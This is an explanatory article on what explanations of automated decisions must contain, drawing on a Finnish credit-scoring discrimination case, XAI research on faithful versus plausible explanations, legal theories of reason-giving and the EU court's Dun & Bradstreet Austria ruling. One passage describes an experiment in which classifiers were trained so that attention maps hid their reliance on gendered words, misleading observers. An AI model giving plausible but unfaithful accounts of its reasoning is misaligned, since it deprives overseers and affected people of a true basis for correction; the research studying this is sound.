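# Step-by-step explanations of automated decisions in law and language tasks: why they are demanded and what would count as one

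## What is someone asking for when they ask a machine to explain its decision?

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of how or why a computer system reached a result about a person, such as a refusal of credit or a low ranking for a job. Lenders, employers, welfare agencies and criminal courts all use such systems. The person the system decides about (the decision subject), an official who reviews the decision, or an engineer who maintains the software may want to know why the system reached its result. Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that develops methods for answering them. Data protection law in the European Union also gives decision subjects a right to certain information. People who ask for an explanation do not all want the same thing, and an answer that satisfies one of them can be useless to another.

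### One refusal and three people who ask about it

In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a sparsely populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit. The lender, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down, although he had no record of missed payments. According to *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group that studies automated decisions, he asked the company to justify the refusal. It first replied that its decision required no justification, then pointed to a credit score from an outside service. He went to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, a public official, who investigated for more than a year. The score turned out to be based on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, and the company never looked at his income. The scoring system assigned points according to the share of people in each group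 who had poor credit records, so men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers.

The ombudsman took the case to Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal, which in March 2018 prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a fine of 100,000 euros if it continued. In a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, the ombudsman said that, as far as her office knew, other creditors scored applicants in a similar way.

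*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) lists three conditions under which people usually think a decision-maker owes someone an explanation: the decision affects another person, knowing whether it was a mistake would be useful, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. *What to explain when explaining is difficult?* (Asghari, Birner and colleagues, 2021) describes a man with a clean payment record who cannot get credit for building materials. His case meets all three conditions. He wants to know what counted against him, whether it should have, and what he can do now. A general description of how credit scoring works would not help him much. The paper uses his case to argue that what matters legally to a refused applicant is whether this particular decision was wrong.

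As reconstructed in Sargeant and Magnusson's *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), the tribunal asked whether each input bore on the individual applicant's likelihood of repaying and whether the law allowed a lender to use it. For place of residence, the lender had produced no evidence that figures for an area indicate one resident's ability to pay. Women did score higher in the system, but the law forbids lenders to use gender at all, so statistics could not justify using it. FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial regulator, adds in its summary that the tribunal found the use of native language particularly reprehensible and thought age acceptable mainly for young applicants. To reach these conclusions, the tribunal needed to know which facts the system used and how the lender could justify using them, but not how the system calculated its scores.

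An engineer who has to repair the system needs to know how it behaves over thousands of applicants, where the errors fall, which inputs to remove and what to replace them with. The tribunal named income, expenditure, debts, assets and type of employment contract among the missing inputs. Deleting the gender field would not be enough, because, as Sargeant and Magnusson note, nearly every other input may also carry some information about protected characteristics. This work is debugging, which *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists, along with selecting inputs and improving training data, among developers' main uses for explanations.

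The engineer has so far been the best served of the three. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews that methods for explaining single decisions were mainly used by engineers and data scientists, who used them to check models before release. Organisations seldom showed the results to the people affected. Two years later, Asghari and colleagues similarly complained that research had concentrated on developers and expert users such as doctors, and had mostly left out lay people. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) adds to these three the human operator who must approve or stop a system's outputs, and Asghari and colleagues add advocacy groups, who look for patterns that no single applicant can see.

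### Written rules and learned parameters

How hard it is to answer any of these people depends partly on how the system was built. In the older kind of program, people write the rules. A lender's staff might write rules to refuse anyone who has an unpaid debt on the register or whose monthly repayments would exceed a set share of income. The program can log which rules applied to which facts, and that log already shows the steps from the application to the refusal. The rules may be foolish or unlawful, but a person chose each one, and another person can read and challenge it. Asghari and colleagues rate such systems high on explainability and usually poor on performance, since many real problems are hard to express as logical formulae. A rule for recognising a tumour on a scan, for example, would be very hard to write down.

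Developers build a learned system from past cases with known outcomes, such as borrowers who did and did not repay, instead of writing its rules by hand. They choose a type of formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. They then train the model by repeatedly running the past cases through the formula, comparing its predictions with the actual outcomes, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. In Sargeant and Magnusson's notation, the finished model p̂(*y* | *x*) estimates the probability of an outcome *y*, such as default, for a person with recorded attributes *x*. The lender then picks a threshold τ and grants credit if the estimated probability of default is at most τ.

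Nobody enters a reason at any point in that procedure. The parameters hold whatever values made the errors small. One can print them, along with every multiplication and addition that uses them, but the printout contains no line of the form "refused because his debts are too high", because training never required the model to produce one.

Asghari and colleagues give an example from radiology. A neural network (a learned model built from many layers of simple calculations) trained on scans labelled "tumour" or "no tumour" may learn to predict the label well. If doctors also want it to show where the tumour is, someone must mark the regions on the training scans. If they want medical reasons, someone must annotate the scans with those reasons, and probably annotate many more scans than before. Much of the appeal of such models is that developers can skip this labour, which is partly why the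 explanations are missing.

Both hand-written rules and learned models can be easy or hard to understand. A person can read a small decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that a computer has learned from data, but a very large tree is no help to an applicant, even if a person wrote it. The Finnish score, as AlgorithmWatch describes it, was mathematically simple and converted group statistics into points. The applicant did not know how it worked because the company did not tell him. A year after the tribunal ruled, another Finnish authority, the data protection ombudsman, found a similar fault. In EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice that the European Data Protection Board republished, the ombudsman concluded that Svea Ekonomi's notices did not describe the logic of its processing well enough for an applicant to understand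 the grounds of a decision.

### What "why?" runs together

Someone who asks "Why did you refuse me?" may want to know what caused the decision, including what went into the system and what the system did with it. They may want a justification, an account of why the decision is right or lawful, whatever process produced it. Or they may want to know what would have had to be different for the decision to change.

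People switch between these meanings in ordinary speech, and so do careful authors. Doshi-Velez and colleagues say that people who want a decision explained usually mean "the reasons or justifications for that particular outcome". In the same paragraph, however, they define an explanation as a human-interpretable description of how a decision-maker got from certain inputs to a certain conclusion. This describes a causal account, which can be complete and correct even if the decision is indefensible.

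In the Finnish case, each question has a clearly different answer. The cause of the refusal was a score built from four facts about groups the man belonged to. The lender justified its decision by arguing that the law requires creditworthiness checks and that its method was a proportionate way to make them; the tribunal accepted the aim but rejected the method. The result would have changed, and he would have got the credit, if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

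That last answer is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision. It was strong evidence of discrimination but worthless as advice, since he could hardly act on it. He might have managed to get a pay rise, but that would have made no difference because pay was not one of the system's inputs. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) distinguishes between asking why the result differs from the one a person expected and asking how to change the case to get another result.

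A justification can also be sound and have nothing to do with the cause of the decision. Suppose the same system refuses a second applicant, who is deep in debt, because he speaks Finnish. A lawyer for the company could credibly defend the refusal by citing his debts, and might even show that it was right, but this would not explain why the system refused him.

### Kinds of explanation, and two ways of being good

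Researchers distinguish global explanations, which describe the inputs a model uses and how it generally treats them, from local explanations, which account for a single decision. The usual advice is to give the applicant a local explanation and the engineer a global one. This is sensible but incomplete, because discrimination tends to show up only in comparison with other people. An applicant who learned only his own total of points would not have found out that women start with more.

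They also distinguish explanations by where they come from. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, so it needs no separate explanation. When nobody can follow a model, developers use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method or text supplies after the decision. One common type is a heat map that colours the words or image regions that supposedly mattered most. Another is a short paragraph in plain language, sometimes written by a second model. Asghari and colleagues, following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, doubt that post-hoc methods suffice where the stakes are high, because these methods act on the model from outside.

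The standard account of what makes an explanation good is a short opinion piece on language software, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). It separates two properties that researchers had often confused. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately represents how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper's example is a text generator that developers attach to a model and train on explanations written by people. The generator learns to produce similar explanations, with no guarantee that they match what the model did. The paper also describes a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that the judge takes to be the model's own reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful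 explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

*Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with text classifiers that relied heavily on gendered words such as pronouns. These models compute "attention" weights, which determine how strongly each word feeds into the next stage of the calculation, and many people read a map of those weights as showing which words the model relied on. The experimenters penalized the models during training for putting attention on the gendered words. The models kept using those words, but the map no longer highlighted them, and people who looked at it thought the models were unbiased.

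Readers cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model just by reading it more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need the explanation. For the same reason, they think models labelled "interpretable" should be tested in the same way as post-hoc methods. They also think it is a mistake to expect perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and will be wrong for some inputs. The useful question is how faithful it is, and for which cases. Bibal and colleagues remark that the most faithful explanation of an opaque model is the model itself, if one ignores whether anybody can understand it.

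### The claim that an explanation must show each step

Many people who ask for explanations want more than any of these definitions requires. They think an adequate explanation must show each logical step between the facts and the decision. Some legal language seems to support them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved". Asghari and colleagues compare the regulation with the directive it replaced and take "logic" to mean "the structure and sequence of the data processing". But they do not think this always obliges a company to disclose its whole technical method, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in a credit-scoring case that neither a formula nor a description of every step is an adequate explanation to the person affected.

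The claim is also less definite than it sounds, because "logical step" can mean a step in the computation or a step in an argument, where one consideration supports a conclusion that a person can accept or dispute. In a program of written rules the two largely coincide, because the line the computer executes is also the premise the lender would have to defend. A learned model's computation has a great many steps, all on record, but it is far from obvious that any of them is a step in an argument. A tribunal plainly wants the steps of an argument, though an engineer might want those of the computation. The most useful thing anyone told the Finnish applicant was that a woman would have got the credit, which gives neither kind of step.

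## Why does the law expect reasons, and how many steps must they show?

Lawyers use "reason-giving" to mean stating the grounds of a decision. Judges do it in written judgments, and courts often require public agencies to do it too. The reasons they give justify the decision but may reveal little about what caused it. People who ask a machine for each logical step are often asking for something structured like a careful judgment. Legal theory describes that structure fairly exactly, but courts demand much less than the theory sets out.

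### What reasons are for

Giving reasons is partly a matter of respect. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) quotes with approval the administrative law scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that coercion without reasons "denies our moral agency and our political standing". An official who refuses someone without giving reasons does not treat them as a person who can follow an argument and answer it. This holds even when an answer would not change the decision. Supreme courts write opinions even though nobody can appeal their rulings, and the losing side can at least criticise those opinions in public.

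Reasons also help people correct mistakes. Someone who knows why a decision was made can argue against it, or can see that an appeal would fail and avoid the expense. The Finnish applicant could not object to a score based on his mother tongue when he did not know the score existed.

A higher court needs reasons for a similar purpose. Appeal judges typically accept the trial court's findings of fact and reconsider only the legal arguments (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2023, *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*). They can hardly do that unless the trial judge has recorded those arguments.

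The duty to give reasons can also affect a decision before anyone reads them. Writing slows decision-makers down and leads them to drop some conclusions. The American legal theorist Frederick Schauer notes in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that judges talk about judgments that "will not write". Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, also observe that decision-makers sometimes abandon an outcome because they cannot build a convincing justification for it.

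Finally, published reasons let people outside the case learn what the law is. Valvoda and colleagues treat satisfactory explanations of decisions as part of the rule of law, since people cannot obey or criticise rules they cannot understand. This matters most in common law countries such as England and the United States, where the decision in one case sets a rule for later cases with similar facts.

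Wasserman Rozen and colleagues conclude from a similar list that reason-giving exists mainly to restrain human judgment. They therefore doubt that explanations attached to a machine's output can serve most of the same purposes, since having to produce them does not make the machine more careful. Their argument seems right about restraint, at least for the machine itself. It is less persuasive about correcting errors, because the Finnish tribunal could strike down a score that a computer had added up once it knew the inputs.

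### Why a reason covers more than one case

A reason for one decision can guide others because, as Schauer writes in *Giving Reasons* (1995), to give a reason is typically to give "a rule, principle, standard, norm, or maxim broader than the decision itself". His example in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* is a doctor who says she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol. She implies that high cholesterol is a reason to prescribe statins to other patients too, although something else about a particular patient may outweigh it. When the US Supreme Court held in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) that separate schools are inherently unequal, its reason applied to every segregated public school in the country, not only those in Topeka, Kansas, where the case arose.

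Giving a reason is therefore a commitment. Schauer compares it to a promise, because other people rely on it. If a man tells a friend that he gives money to Oxfam because it feeds starving children, the friend may ask him to support another charity that does the same. He can still refuse, but he has to identify a difference between the charities or admit that he has run out of money. A court is in the same position when a lawyer quotes its earlier words. It may distinguish the earlier case, but the lawyer who wants it to do so has the harder argument.

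Courts do not always keep these commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court refused to let courts enforce agreements that barred black buyers from houses. Its stated reason was that private discrimination becomes an act of the state whenever the state's courts enforce it. Applied consistently, that reason would also have covered racist conditions in wills and property owners who called the police to remove black protesters. The Court was unwilling to extend it that far and avoided mentioning *Shelley* in such cases. Lawyers call a decision "unprincipled" when the court that made it will not apply its own reason to later cases that the reason covers.

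Judges partly choose how broad a reason to give. *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) made a car manufacturer liable to a driver who had bought from a dealer and had no contract with the manufacturer. Judge Cardozo could have stated a rule only for car makers, but he stated one for manufacturers. A broad reason gives more guidance, but it also binds the court in future cases whose facts it cannot foresee. Schauer thinks a court that says little may be aware of this drawback rather than lazy.

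This is also why a reason is useful to a refused borrower. Suppose a lender says, "We refused you because your repayments would take more than half of your income." If it then lends to someone else whose repayments would take the same share, the first applicant can ask what the difference was. Or suppose the Finnish lender had written, "We refused you because you speak Finnish." That reason would have applied to most people in the country, and the company would have had to defend it for all of them.

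### From the rule and the facts to the result

The simplest model of a legal justification is the syllogism: a rule attaches a consequence to doing *T*, this person did *T*, so the consequence applies to them. This works as long as nobody disputes that what the person did counts as *T*, but in litigated cases somebody usually does.

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, fills the gap with further premises, each of which connects a term in the law to a narrower one until the chain reaches the facts. German law punishes murder with life imprisonment, and one of the things that make a killing murder is that the killer acted "treacherously". In Alexy's example, someone has killed a sleeping person, and the question is whether he acted treacherously.

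| Step | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A murderer must go to prison for life. | ∀x (Tx → ORx) |
| 2 | Anyone who kills a person treacherously is a murderer. | ∀x (M¹x → Tx) |
| 3 | Killing treacherously includes killing someone by knowingly exploiting the fact that he suspects nothing and cannot defend himself. | ∀x (M²x → M¹x) |
| 4 | Anyone who kills a sleeper who has taken no special precautions against attack exploits that fact. | ∀x (Sx → M²x) |
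| 5 | The defendant, *a*, killed a sleeper who had taken no such precautions. | Sa |
| 6 | The defendant must go to prison for life. | ORa |

The symbol ∀x means "for every person x", and the arrow means "if … then". *T* is the term in the rule, *OR* the legal consequence, *S* the description of what happened, and *M*¹ and *M*² the links between *T* and *S*. A harder case may need more links. Line 6 follows from the first five by logic alone.

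Legal theorists call such a derivation the internal justification of the judgment. Alexy's *A Theory of Legal Argumentation*, published in English in 1989, sets out rules for it. A justification must cite at least one general norm, and the judgment must follow logically from that norm and the other premises. If there is doubt whether the case falls under a term, a further rule must settle it. The steps must continue until they reach words whose application to the case is beyond dispute, and the judge should spell out as many steps as possible.

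Without steps 3 and 4, the judge could write only that the defendant killed a sleeper treacherously and must therefore go to prison for life. A reader would not know what the judge took treachery to be, or what would follow if the victim had been drunk, or awake with his back turned. With the steps written out, the defence can attack a particular one. It might deny step 4 by arguing that a sleeper is not aware of anything and so is not "unsuspecting" in the way that someone chatting to his killer would be. The words about precautions limit step 4, so it does not settle the case of a victim who posted a guard at his door. The chain stops at "sleeper" because nobody in the case disputes what the word means. Whether the victim was asleep is a matter for witnesses.

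A judge must give as many steps as possible, but only until reaching undisputed words. Without that stopping point, the judge could go on to define sleep, and then the terms of that definition. The number of steps needed therefore depends on the case. If everyone agrees that the killing was treacherous, steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary, while a case about an unusual victim may need several more. Each step is useful because it brings a disputed term closer to the facts, which the multiplications in a credit model do not do.

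No one can guarantee that a word will stay beyond dispute, because even precise language can become vague when an unforeseen case arises. Legal philosophers call this open texture. Schauer's example is the rule that contracts for the sale of land must be in writing. The rule is clear enough in ordinary sales, but it is less clear whether it applies when someone sells the right to build in the air above a plot, or the right to cross it to a beach.

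### Why complete steps are not enough

The derivation shows that the defendant must go to prison for life if the first five lines are true, but it gives no reason to accept any of them. Suppose the defence argues that treachery requires a betrayal of trust, and that a stranger who climbs in through a window betrays nobody. Logic cannot settle whether this definition is better than the one in step 3. But if the defence's definition replaces step 3, and treachery is the only ground for calling the killing murder, the life sentence no longer follows.

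The judge must also defend the premises themselves, which Alexy calls external justification. Lawyers defend premises by appealing to the wording of the statute, its purpose, the legislature's intent, earlier decisions, the consequences of each reading, and sometimes justice. They disagree about which of these arguments count. In Schauer's account of the American debate, some judges consult legislative records, while others object that the legislators voted only on the text.

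A lender's reasoning can also be free of logical gaps. The company refuses everyone whose score falls below a certain number, this man's score is below it, and so the company refuses him. The lender could add earlier steps showing how he got each of his points. But the Finnish tribunal objected to the lender's premises, and more steps of the same kind would not have met its objections.

Alexy defends the deduction against the objection that it is an empty formality if all the real decisions fall in the external justification. He replies that its form shows what kinds of premises a judgment needs and how they must fit together. The example supports this modest claim, since without step 3 the defence would not have known which definition to attack. Jānis Musts goes further than this objection in *The Sense of the Terms "Internal Justification" and "External Justification"*, arguing that Alexy's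 two notions contradict each other, though he thinks the contradiction can be avoided.

A different rule may also apply and lead to a different result. Sometimes a rule about rules settles the conflict, such as that a constitution overrides a statute or a later statute overrides an earlier one, and the judge can then add another deduction. Often, though, both sides have good reasons and the judge has to weigh them. Rotolo and Sartor see this as a reason to give up purely deductive models, which they think do not capture competing rules, exceptions or the adversarial character of legal argument. They instead describe a justification as a set of arguments that defeats the arguments against it.

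Alexy's example of weighing is a German case about a satirical magazine, *Titanic*. The magazine had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple", and a court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Federal Constitutional Court treated the award as a serious interference with freedom of expression, which only an equally serious injury to the officer could justify. It thought "born Murderer" caused a moderate injury at most, because the magazine had a running joke of giving many people absurd birth names. It considered "cripple" a serious humiliation, so the award could stand only for that insult.

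These steps are also explicit, and a reader can follow them. But each assigns a grade (light, moderate or serious), and someone has to judge whether the grade is right. Alexy holds that such judgments are not arbitrary, since the court gave understandable reasons for them, but he concedes that one can dispute whether "born Murderer" was really so mild. Writing out the steps shows the reader where these judgments are made.

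### What courts ask for in practice

Courts rarely require anything like Alexy's table. The leading Canadian case on officials' reasons is the Supreme Court's decision in *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living there under false names. Nearly everyone born in Canada is a citizen, except the children of diplomats and of any "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". The registrar of citizenship decided that the spies were such employees and cancelled his citizenship certificate.

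When a Canadian court reviews a decision of this kind, it usually asks whether the decision was reasonable rather than substituting its own. A reasonable decision shows "justification, transparency and intelligibility", according to the judgment excerpted in caselaw.ninja's *Reasonableness Review*. Its reasoning must be "both rational and logical", and the decision must be justified in light of the facts and the law. According to Isfeld's *Case notes on the SCC trilogy*, a court should be able to trace the reasoning without meeting a fatal flaw, but it should not hunt for every error. If the reasons reveal no rational chain of analysis, the decision cannot stand, and judges may not invent better reasons to support it, as Daly adds in *One Year of Vavilov*.

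The majority required officials to deal with the central issues and main arguments that the parties raised, but not to answer every argument or make an express finding on each minor point that leads to the conclusion. This is looser than Alexy's request for as many steps as possible, but it agrees with his other rule, since in both the amount of reasoning depends on what is in dispute.

The registrar's decision was deductively valid, so it had what Alexy calls internal justification. The children of a foreign government's employees do not become citizens by birth, Vavilov's parents were such employees, and so he was not a citizen. The Supreme Court of Canada nevertheless dismissed the government's appeal, and Vavilov kept his citizenship. The decision lacked external justification because the registrar had not dealt with other parts of the same section, international treaties and earlier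 cases, all of which suggested that the exception covered only people with diplomatic privileges and immunities.

The Court applied the same approach in 2025 in *Pepa*, a case about who may appeal against an order to leave Canada. The majority started from the tribunal's reasons and looked for serious flaws in their coherence or rationality, according to York University's *Reasonable Findings, Questionable Remedies* (2025). It concluded that the only reasonable reading of the provision required the person's visa to be valid on arrival, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2025). Two judges rejected that outcome, and a third agreed with it but not with the remedy. All the judges had the same tribunal reasons, but they disagreed about what those reasons and the statute would support.

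### Decisions that need few reasons or none

The law does not always demand reasons, and courts usually decide without giving them. In the term that began in October 2006, according to Schauer, the US Supreme Court received 8,922 requests to hear a case and decided 73 with full opinions after argument. It typically rejected the others with a single sentence. Trial judges routinely say "sustained" or "overruled" without explanation, and a trial would stall if they had to justify each ruling.

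Appeal courts have also cut back on the reasons they give. Between 1986 and 2008, the number of federal appeals in the United States rose by 110 per cent, while the number of judges rose by 15 per cent. The courts dealt with many of the easy cases by ruling on the spot or by writing the parties a short opinion that set no precedent. Schauer defends these short opinions because the parties learn why they won or lost, and the court avoids a commitment whose effects it has not thought through. A court can therefore give reasons to the people affected without setting a rule for future cases, although the same document usually does both.

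The jury is the most striking exception. Doshi-Velez and colleagues explain that in the United States, nobody can compel jurors to say why they believed a witness or drew an inference, even when much depends on it. One argument for this is that jurors who had to answer to the public might prefer a popular verdict to a correct one. Another is that endless challenges to verdicts would clog the courts and weaken confidence in trials. Schauer adds that twelve people may agree on a verdict without agreeing on the grounds for it, and compares them to voters in a secret ballot.

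Elsewhere the law has made reasons irrelevant. A person injured by a badly designed product can often recover damages under strict liability, which requires the manufacturer to pay whether or not it was careless, so how it arrived at the design doesn't matter. Before 1969 an American couple could divorce only by proving wrongdoing by one of them, such as adultery or desertion. Every state now lets couples divorce without giving a specific explanation, largely because people came to see the old inquiry as intrusive. Some national security decisions are also exempt. An American agency has to explain a new policy in public, but when it applies the policy to one person, a court usually asks only whether the decision was arbitrary.

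Doshi-Velez and colleagues attribute this patchwork to the benefits and drawbacks of explanation, social norms, the risk of outside pressure on the decision-maker, and some historical accident. The time explanations take is easy to underrate. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes, but she would see fewer patients. Hospitals therefore expect such explanations from new doctors and not from experienced ones.

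The reasons the law requires can vary within a single criminal case. A jury that finds the defendant guilty gives no reasons, but the judge who then passes sentence must explain the sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge any error.

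## What do laws on automated decisions require to be explained?

A company that turns a customer away does not normally have to give the kind of written reasons that a court or public agency must. Laws on automated decisions often require an explanation, but they differ on what it must include. American lenders need only name the main factors, while a French agency must describe the operations its system carried out. The European Union's highest court examined the question closely in a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth 10 euros a month.

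### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment rated her as too great a risk. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that specialises in them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". That phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, and Article 15 lets people find out what an organisation does with their data.

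The company challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from disclosing more. It had already sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally towards it. In October 2019 the court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had reached the score. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing further, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court.

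That court noticed that the company's explanation did not fit the refusal. The score the company had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the profiling behind the refusal had concluded that she could not be relied on to pay 10 euros a month. The company had apparently explained a different calculation from the one used to refuse her. CK could see the mismatch only because she knew about the refusal. If the false explanation had shown a poor score, it would have matched the outcome, and nobody would have had much reason to doubt it.

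The court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that went into each factor, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer. The Vienna court thought no one could verify the company's account without such a list, and asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

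To illustrate such a disclosure, suppose a company adds up points for three facts and accepts anyone with at least 50.

| Fact | Applicant | Points | Next band up | Points in that band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 2 years | 15 | 4 years or more | 25 |
| Time in current job | 1 year | 10 | 2 years or more | 18 |
| Other phone contracts | 3 | 15 | 2 or fewer | 20 |

The applicant has 40 points, so the company refuses her. With the formula, her values and the bands, she can redo the sum. She would also notice if the company had recorded two years at an address where she had lived for five. But a real model may have hundreds of inputs that affect one another, and the same four items would fill many pages that she could not use.

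### Neither the formula nor every step

The Court of Justice began with the regulation's wording, which varies between the EU's official languages. The Dutch version has "useful" where the English has "meaningful", and the Court treated the different meanings as complementary. The Czech version has a word for "procedure" where the English has "logic", and the Polish has one for "principles". The Court included both in its definition, which is broader than the "structure and sequence" of processing that Asghari and colleagues had taken the phrase to mean.

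The court then considered what the information is for. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that machines make alone. Where a company may make such decisions, the person affected can usually ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the result. She can hardly do this well without understanding the reasons for the decision. In paragraph 57 of its judgment, the court therefore found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result.

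Lawyers had argued for years about whether such a right existed. The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of a decision only in recital 71 of its preamble, and Article 22(3) omits it from the list of safeguards. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had denied that the right existed in a 2017 paper, *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. The Court based the right on Article 15 rather than Article 22, and used the recital to interpret that article.

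Under paragraph 58, the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A company that describes a neater calculation than the one it ran has therefore not complied. In CK's case, paragraph 65 requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference if its real profiling produced a different result from the equally weighted score.

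Paragraph 59 is the part of the judgment most relevant to the demand for each logical step. A company does not satisfy the GDPR by sending a complex formula or a detailed description of every step of the decision, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A lender with three written rules could set out every step in three sentences, and the Court's reasoning gives no ground for rejecting that answer, since it objects only to length and difficulty. The judgment does not forbid disclosing a formula, but a company that sends only a formula still owes an explanation.

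The Court also endorsed official guidelines that tell organisations to find simple ways of conveying the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. According to paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, however complex the system is. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), though, states that she must understand which data the system used "and how". The release is not binding, but its wording fits the rest of the judgment better, because paragraph 58 requires an explanation of the procedure and principles, which a list of inputs would not provide.

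Paragraph 62 adds that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. In the invented example, the company could write: "We would have accepted you if you had lived at your address for four years." The applicant would easily understand this counterfactual explanation. But she would also have been accepted with two years in her job and one fewer phone contract, although neither change alone would have been enough. The judgment does not settle which of these true statements the company should choose, and a company might prefer the one that draws least attention to a factor it would rather not discuss. The Court said only that a national court "could" accept such an answer, so a company cannot assume it will be enough.

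These paragraphs do not require a company to defend the factors it uses. CK might learn that her address lowered her score, but not why anyone should infer from it that she would not pay a phone bill. She can raise that when she contests the decision, but she has to make the argument herself. In Alexy's terms, the right gives her something like a short version of the internal justification.

### Who sees the trade secrets

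Under Austrian law, a person generally had no right of access to her data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this. Someone has to weigh the competing interests in each case, and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

A company that thinks an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's personal data must now give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides whether the applicant may see all of it or only part. The GDPR's preamble states that protecting secrets should not result in a refusal to provide all information. A company therefore cannot decide alone whether its secrecy claim is valid, as Dun & Bradstreet in effect had done since 2019.

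For CK, this matters most for the expert's last item, the list of other customers' scores. The list could show whether the same rule had produced her score, but it contains other people's data. The Vienna court had suggested that a judge or an authority might check the scores instead, and the ruling allows this. A judge with an expert's help can also use a formula that would mean little to CK. She then has to trust a check that she cannot repeat, and the judge may have to tell her the outcome without revealing everything it is based on.

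The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court. The court in Vienna therefore had to settle the text that Dun & Bradstreet must send and decide which of the expert's items CK should receive.

### Which decisions the right covers

Article 15(1)(h) concerns decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Credit agencies used to argue that they only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court rejected this argument in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about Germany's best-known credit agency. As Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises it, calculating a score is itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the duty to explain the score would fall on the lender, which lacks the information,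 rather than on the agency that has it. *SCHUFA* did not determine how much the agency must explain, so the Vienna court still wanted an answer to that question in CK's case.

The word "solely" still excludes many decisions. Article 22 does not apply if a bank employee seriously considers a score along with other evidence, but a token check is not enough to avoid it. Uber drivers in the Netherlands challenged the company in court after its systems flagged them for suspected fraud and their accounts were deactivated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the human review described by Uber to be little more than symbolic. In related cases it also ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to disclose certain personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article by the German news site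 netzpolitik.org.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would rewrite parts of the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026 a draft from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, and EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position and that the proposal had attracted more than 1,000 amendments. Articles 15 and 22 therefore still apply in late 2026 as they did when the Court ruled on CK's case.

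A person has to request an explanation under Article 15, so changes to the rules on requests could matter as much as a new Article 22. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council's text would let an organisation treat a request as excessive if the organisation proved "an abusive intention". The law firm gives the example of someone who sends many nearly identical requests purely to cause harm. The Commission's proposal worried trade unions more, because it might let an employer refuse a request from a worker who wanted evidence for an employment dispute.

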